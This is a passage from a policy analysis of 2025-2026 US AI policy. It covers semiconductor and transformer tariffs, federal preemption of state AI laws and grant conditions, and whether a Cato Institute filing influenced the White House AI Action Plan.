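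One of those laws is Section 301, which permits tariffs against unfair foreign trade practices. On 25 November, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) found that 14 economies burden American commerce by maintaining more manufacturing capacity than markets need. Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reported a proposed cap of 15% for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and the European Union. China's rate could reach 40% if its trade truce with Washington collapses. No tariff takes effect until after a public hearing on 25 January 2027. Mexico supplies both servers and transformers, and the administration has so far proposed no new tariff on it, according to Stevenson's *List of Countries Hit By New Trump Tariffs* (2026).

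The draft for Taiwan would again spare the most expensive AI hardware. The Taiwanese journalist 羅 (2026) found in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* that the list of exclusions covers servers, processors, memory chips and network switches. It also covers raw materials and goods that the United States would struggle to buy elsewhere, so officials have accepted much of Mittelsteadt's simplest argument. But power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers are exempt only if they are for civil aircraft. A company that imports a finished server rack from Taiwan would pay no duty, while one that imports the power supplies and assembles the rack in Texas would pay duty on them. This would reward assembly abroad, when the administration wants it done in the United States.

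### The case for security and reshoring

The administration's case for chip tariffs starts from US dependence on foreign suppliers. Trump wrote in the January proclamation that the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it requires. Radar, missiles, power grids and hospitals all need chips. A war or blockade that cut off Asian factories could do far more damage than a few years of higher prices, so someone who fears one might accept the higher prices as insurance.

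Mittelsteadt treated tariffs almost entirely as a cost and a cause of supply disruption, and never considered whether a more secure supply might be worth some extra cost. The omission matters most for chips, where domestic production can grow, and less for tantalum, because a tariff cannot improve the quality of American ore.

Tariffs can also give Washington bargaining power. The administration has negotiated an agreement with Taiwan that includes $250 billion of new direct investment in the United States and at least as much in credit guarantees, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual Track Approach*. In return, companies that verifiably expand American capacity would receive preferential treatment under the chip tariffs. Supporters can fairly argue that the threat of a tariff helped secure these promises, even though few importers have paid one.

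It is hard to tell how much of the investment the threat produced. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, was already building in Arizona with CHIPS subsidies when it announced another $100 billion of American investment in March 2025. Companies also may not build everything they pledge, and the same caution applies to the $1 trillion in the filing. Trump has also kept the option of taxing chipmaking equipment, which would make new American factories more expensive unless the planned offsets covered the cost.

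The excess-capacity tariffs have a weaker connection to AI. CCIA pointed out that computing equipment is in short supply, so a policy against surplus production does not fit it. Gundermann (2026) argued in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the proposed tariffs would hurt American efforts to reduce overcapacity, the problem they are meant to address.

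### Costs and supplies by late 2026

No known study has measured how much the tariffs of 2025 and 2026 have added to data centre costs. The most detailed estimates are projections for a tariff that does not yet exist. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, calculated that a 25% tariff on all semiconductors and servers would put $900 billion of planned investment at risk between 2027 and 2031, or $180 billion a year. That is double its June estimate of $90 billion a year, mainly because companies now plan to build much more. CCIA's members would save money if the government followed its advice.

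Data centre equipment has become more expensive, but tariffs explain little of the increase. CCIA found in census data that the average value of a processing unit imported from Mexico rose three and a half times between 2019 and 2025, while the number of units fell by 9%. Buyers were choosing more powerful machines, and servers were exempt from the April 2025 tariffs for most of that year. AI companies have also bought so much memory that they have caused a worldwide shortage and driven up prices. The January duty cannot have caused that shortage, because it applies to certain logic chips and products containing them, not to memory sold separately.

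The administration exempted most of the chips and servers that American data centres use from tariffs, so Mittelsteadt's prediction about chip prices remains largely untested. The boom in investment therefore does not show that chip tariffs are harmless. His warning about steel is right about the direction of the effect, but the effect is probably small.

The transformer shortage has lasted, as he expected. Alimento (2026), in *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain*, reported that transformer imports and prices both doubled between 2019 and 2025, and that some utilities now order five years ahead. Much of that increase came before the new tariffs. Alimento traced part of the problem to a shortage of grain-oriented electrical steel, which is used in transformer cores.

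The retaliation Mittelsteadt feared has come in other goods. China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in 2025, and the Climate Leadership Council links the resulting fall in shipments to stoppages on American production lines. In October, China added controls on some foreign products that contain rare earths processed in China. It has since paused these later controls, but similar rules could one day cover transformers from friendly countries if their makers use Chinese components. None of China, Canada or Mexico is known to have cut off transformer exports, and data-centre construction has not halted.

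In August 2026, Trump also declared an emergency and moved to block some foreign-made equipment from the grid (Walton, 2026, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*). Manufacturers asked for clearer rules, especially for software and digital products whose country of origin is hard to establish. By November, industry groups supported the aim of a secure grid but warned that restrictions based on where a component comes from, regardless of what it does, threatened investment (Trabish, 2026, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*).

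## The rest of the Action Plan and the question of influence

The Action Plan deals with state AI laws and the powers of federal agencies, both of which Mittelsteadt left out of the filing. His colleague Jennifer Huddleston set out Cato's position on them in two other documents. That position helps explain why Mittelsteadt welcomed some of the plan's provisions and rejected one that seems to serve the same end.

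### Congress, agencies and the states

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, giving federal agencies many tasks on AI. In *White House Overreach on AI*, her March testimony to a House subcommittee, Huddleston (2024) objected that the order moved the country from light-touch regulation towards a system of permissions. She also argued that a president should not build a regulatory regime while Congress was still debating one.

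Her main example was Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national security. She said the order required developers of high-risk AI to submit to government-run "red teaming", which means trying to make a model misbehave. This was an overstatement, because the order required companies to report the results of their own tests. Her constitutional argument doesn't depend on that error. She said Congress might choose to impose such a duty, but a president who claims the power is hard to restrain afterwards, and a later president may use it for different ends.

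In September 2025 Huddleston applied the same reasoning to the states. AI services cross state borders, so one state's rules can raise costs or make products unavailable everywhere. She argued that Congress should write any necessary regulation and that states should not be able to add to it. States could still regulate their own use of AI, including police use, and enforce general laws.

Her figures came from privacy law. One projection put the cost of differing state privacy laws at more than $1 trillion by 2032, and California estimated that initial compliance with its own law could exceed $55 billion. She had much less evidence on AI, mainly that Colorado had delayed its AI law partly because of the cost.

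Huddleston also wanted Congress to give agencies narrow powers. The Department of Transportation can regulate self-driving cars, she wrote, but should not claim authority over chatbots just because they give out traffic information. Her model was the children's online privacy law, in which Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission specific powers to deal with a specific harm.

### Federal rules and open models

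Much of the Action Plan's section on regulation fits this position. According to the text in AGORA, OSTP would ask the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and OMB would work with agencies to revise or repeal them. The plan also recommends reviewing FTC investigations begun under Biden and seeking to change past orders and settlements that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), another free-market think tank, called the FTC review smart. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cautioned that changing settlements is complex and requires the courts.

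Under another recommendation, which fits the filing less well, the Federal Communications Commission would evaluate whether state AI laws interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. If the commission used a law about telephones and radio to displace state AI rules, it would be claiming the kind of broad authority that Huddleston wanted Congress to withhold.

The plan lets developers decide whether to release their models openly and tries to make computing power easier to get. Start-ups and academics often have to sign long contracts for computing power, so the plan recommends developing spot and forward markets, where they could buy it immediately or agree on a price for later use. It also supports the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing and data. The plan supports open models because they can aid research, help businesses protect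 sensitive data, and extend American influence abroad, while Mittelsteadt had valued the choice they give consumers.

In his Cato Institute statement on the plan, Mittelsteadt praised this support for open models and the "forthcoming effort to analyze federal rules". He had asked for neither in the filing. He also welcomed the plan's attention to AI diplomacy and cybersecurity.

OSTP began looking for burdensome rules two months later. Its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the public until 27 October to identify federal barriers to AI. Many of the problems it describes come from rules written for a human operator or a product that rarely changes. Medical device rules, for example, are designed around discrete updates, so they may work badly for a diagnostic tool that updates continuously. OSTP suggested waivers and pilot programs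 where agencies have discretion, but acknowledged that removing some barriers would require new legislation.

OSTP was also more cautious than the plan's language about "red tape" might suggest. It wrote that the country could not realise AI's benefits through "complete de-regulation", because people need to trust the technology before they adopt it. Huddleston could accept that, since she objected to broad and unauthorised rules, not to every rule.

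### A moratorium from Congress and a condition on grants

Mittelsteadt objected to the plan's approach to state laws. In May 2025 the House had passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the budget bill, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* recounts. Three weeks later, the White House recommended in the plan that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award discretionary AI funding, and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective.

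Mittelsteadt said the plan "erroneously attempts to recreate the failed AI moratorium through AI grants". He expected the grants to be too small to change state laws, so the attempt would distract agencies from funding the best projects without producing uniform rules or deregulation. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, also found it hard to identify significant AI-related federal funding to states. But it considered the grant condition a sensible alternative to broader preemption, provided it targeted rules that actually wasted federal grants. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) also judged the condition reasonable.

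Huddleston had supported the moratorium because it would prevent a patchwork of state laws while Congress debated a national policy. A grant condition cannot do that, because a state can refuse the money and keep its law, and a company that sells nationwide must still comply with that law. The condition also gives officials more discretion. Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* pointed out that agencies could reward or penalise states according to their own judgment.

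The Senate's last version of the moratorium would also have required states to accept it to receive new broadband funds, so anyone who supported that version cannot object to funding conditions in general. The remaining difference is that Congress would have written the moratorium's condition. The Supreme Court has long required Congress to state the terms of grants to states clearly, and an agency that starts weighing a state's AI laws under an existing program may be adding a term that Congress never approved.

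Mittelsteadt did not make this constitutional argument in his short statement. The argument is closer to Huddleston's testimony about Biden and to a warning in a Cato Institute post from late 2025 that creating "legislation" by executive order "raises concerns regardless of the administration". Cato's support for the moratorium is therefore consistent with its opposition to the grant condition, but the full explanation is spread across more than one document.

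### State laws after the Action Plan

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025 through the annual defence bill. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise did not think the bill was the best place for it. Opposition from Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley also made it unlikely that a separate bill would get the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

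In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold certain broadband money from states whose laws it considered onerous. In its post about a draft of the order, Cato had found the lawsuits unobjectionable because the Justice Department could already bring them. It was more worried about the broadband condition and about a proposal for the FTC to decide which state laws affect the truthfulness of AI. It also noted that the next president could revoke the order.

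The broadband program is worth about $42 billion, although the condition applies only to money left over after states have paid for new connections. The program's size still weakens Mittelsteadt's prediction that the sums would be too small to matter. The objection about Congress is stronger here, because broadband grants have much less to do with AI than the plan's AI grants do.

On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework that proposed the method Cato preferred. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome national standard". States could still protect children and consumers, prosecute fraud and decide where companies may build data centres. Cato called this approach constitutionally sound but worried that the framework's proposals on age checks would threaten privacy and speech.

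The bills that followed combined preemption with more regulation than Cato had wanted. On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft in the House that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Other House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

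Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Letting the government stop a release in advance is close to the permission system that Huddleston criticised in 2024. Supporters of light-touch regulation may therefore have to choose between 50 sets of state rules and a single federal regime stricter than many of them.

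In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate that month but expected progress to be slow. Congress is not known to have passed a general preemption law by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What other respondents requested

Several of the plan's provisions match Cato's wider views, but that alone doesn't show that Cato influenced the plan. Two analyses of the public comments offer a partial check. IFP published its analysis in April 2025, three months before the plan. It extracted 4,784 recommendations from the comments of 721 organisations and grouped those that called for similar actions.

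This is useful for seeing what people asked for, but it is a poor measure of how many organisations wanted each thing, because a long submission with 30 recommendations counts for more than a short one with two. IFP's article also gives no error rate for the extraction. It lists the call for "strategic tariffs" among 1,129 recommendations on infrastructure but does not count the organisations that made it, so it cannot show whether Mittelsteadt was in the minority on trade.

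The IAPP compared 755 comments from organisations with the finished plan. It found that the plan reflected common requests for AI education, energy infrastructure and cooperation with industry. Only "a few" organisations had prioritised "woke AI", which the White House made a top priority. The plan left out copyright, privacy legislation and rules for high-risk uses, although organisations often raised them.

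The IAPP did not publish a count for each subject or explain how it classified the comments. "Prioritised" is also ambiguous, because an organisation could make ideological bias a priority by asking the government to act on it or, like Mittelsteadt, by asking it not to. The finding is good evidence that the White House did not get its emphasis on "woke AI" from the consultation, but weaker evidence of what respondents wanted done.

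Other free-market groups made requests similar to Mittelsteadt's on bias. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, told OSTP that the plan should not try to define what is "ideological" or biased, because any definition would favour the government's preferred outcomes. The R Street Institute warned that officials could "weaponize" AI systems against particular groups and asked for a strong defence of free speech. Reason Foundation's *Best practices for development of a federal artificial intelligence action plan* quoted Trump's goal of freedom from ideological bias and argued that this goal called for First Amendment protections.

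R Street and Reason did not make Mittelsteadt's second request, for tariff relief, and TechFreedom's announcement of its comments does not mention tariffs. That makes his pairing of the two requests unusual among these groups, though the tariff argument was familiar. TechNet (2025), a technology trade association, made a similar case in an August letter about semiconductors, arguing that meaningful increases in American capacity would take at least five to seven years.

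The Abundance Institute's filing most closely matched the plan's provisions on state law. In *Comment on Request for Information*, Chilson and Smith (2025) asked agencies to explain when a state's AI rules would disqualify it from federal funds, and named the broadband program that Trump used in December. They also wanted the attorney general to support lawsuits against restrictive state laws. Their proposals on state law are much closer to the plan than Mittelsteadt's, but similarity alone doesn't prove influence.

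### Why a match proves little

Even their claim would be uncertain, because Congress was debating a link between broadband money and state AI laws by the summer of 2025, so the White House had at least one other source for the idea. The same people also exchange arguments outside formal consultations. Adam Thierer testified at the same 2024 hearing as Huddleston, and the comments he signed for R Street quote an article that Mittelsteadt co-wrote. An idea that appears in several submissions may therefore have reached officials years earlier.

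The administration had also chosen its direction before it asked for comments. Trump's order of 23 January called for removing barriers to AI innovation. The plan's review of federal rules cites another order, on deregulation, which he signed on 31 January, six days before the request for information appeared. If, for illustration, the White House had a 95% chance of including this review when nobody asked for it and a 99% chance when a respondent argued for it persuasively, the review would be only about 1.04 times as likely to appear in the second case. Its presence in the plan would then be almost no evidence of influence.

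A distinctive detail shared by both documents would be stronger evidence of influence. If the plan had repeated Mittelsteadt's mistake about gallium arsenide, for example, the repetition would be hard to explain without the filing or a shared source. The plan contains no such detail. Earlier drafts of the plan, or an account from someone who helped write it, could also show whether the filing influenced it, but neither is known to be public.

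We can learn more from a mismatch. The White House adopted the procurement condition, although Mittelsteadt had advised against such efforts. Suppose officials who accepted his advice would still have adopted it 5% of the time, and officials who did not accept his advice would have done so 50% of the time. The condition's adoption would then cut the odds that they had accepted his advice by a factor of ten. Someone may still have read the filing, and his argument may have made the condition milder than it would otherwise have been.

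The absence of tariff relief is weaker evidence because it has another plausible explanation. The Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative handled tariffs, so the advisers who drafted the plan could have agreed with Mittelsteadt about transformers and still left trade policy to their colleagues.
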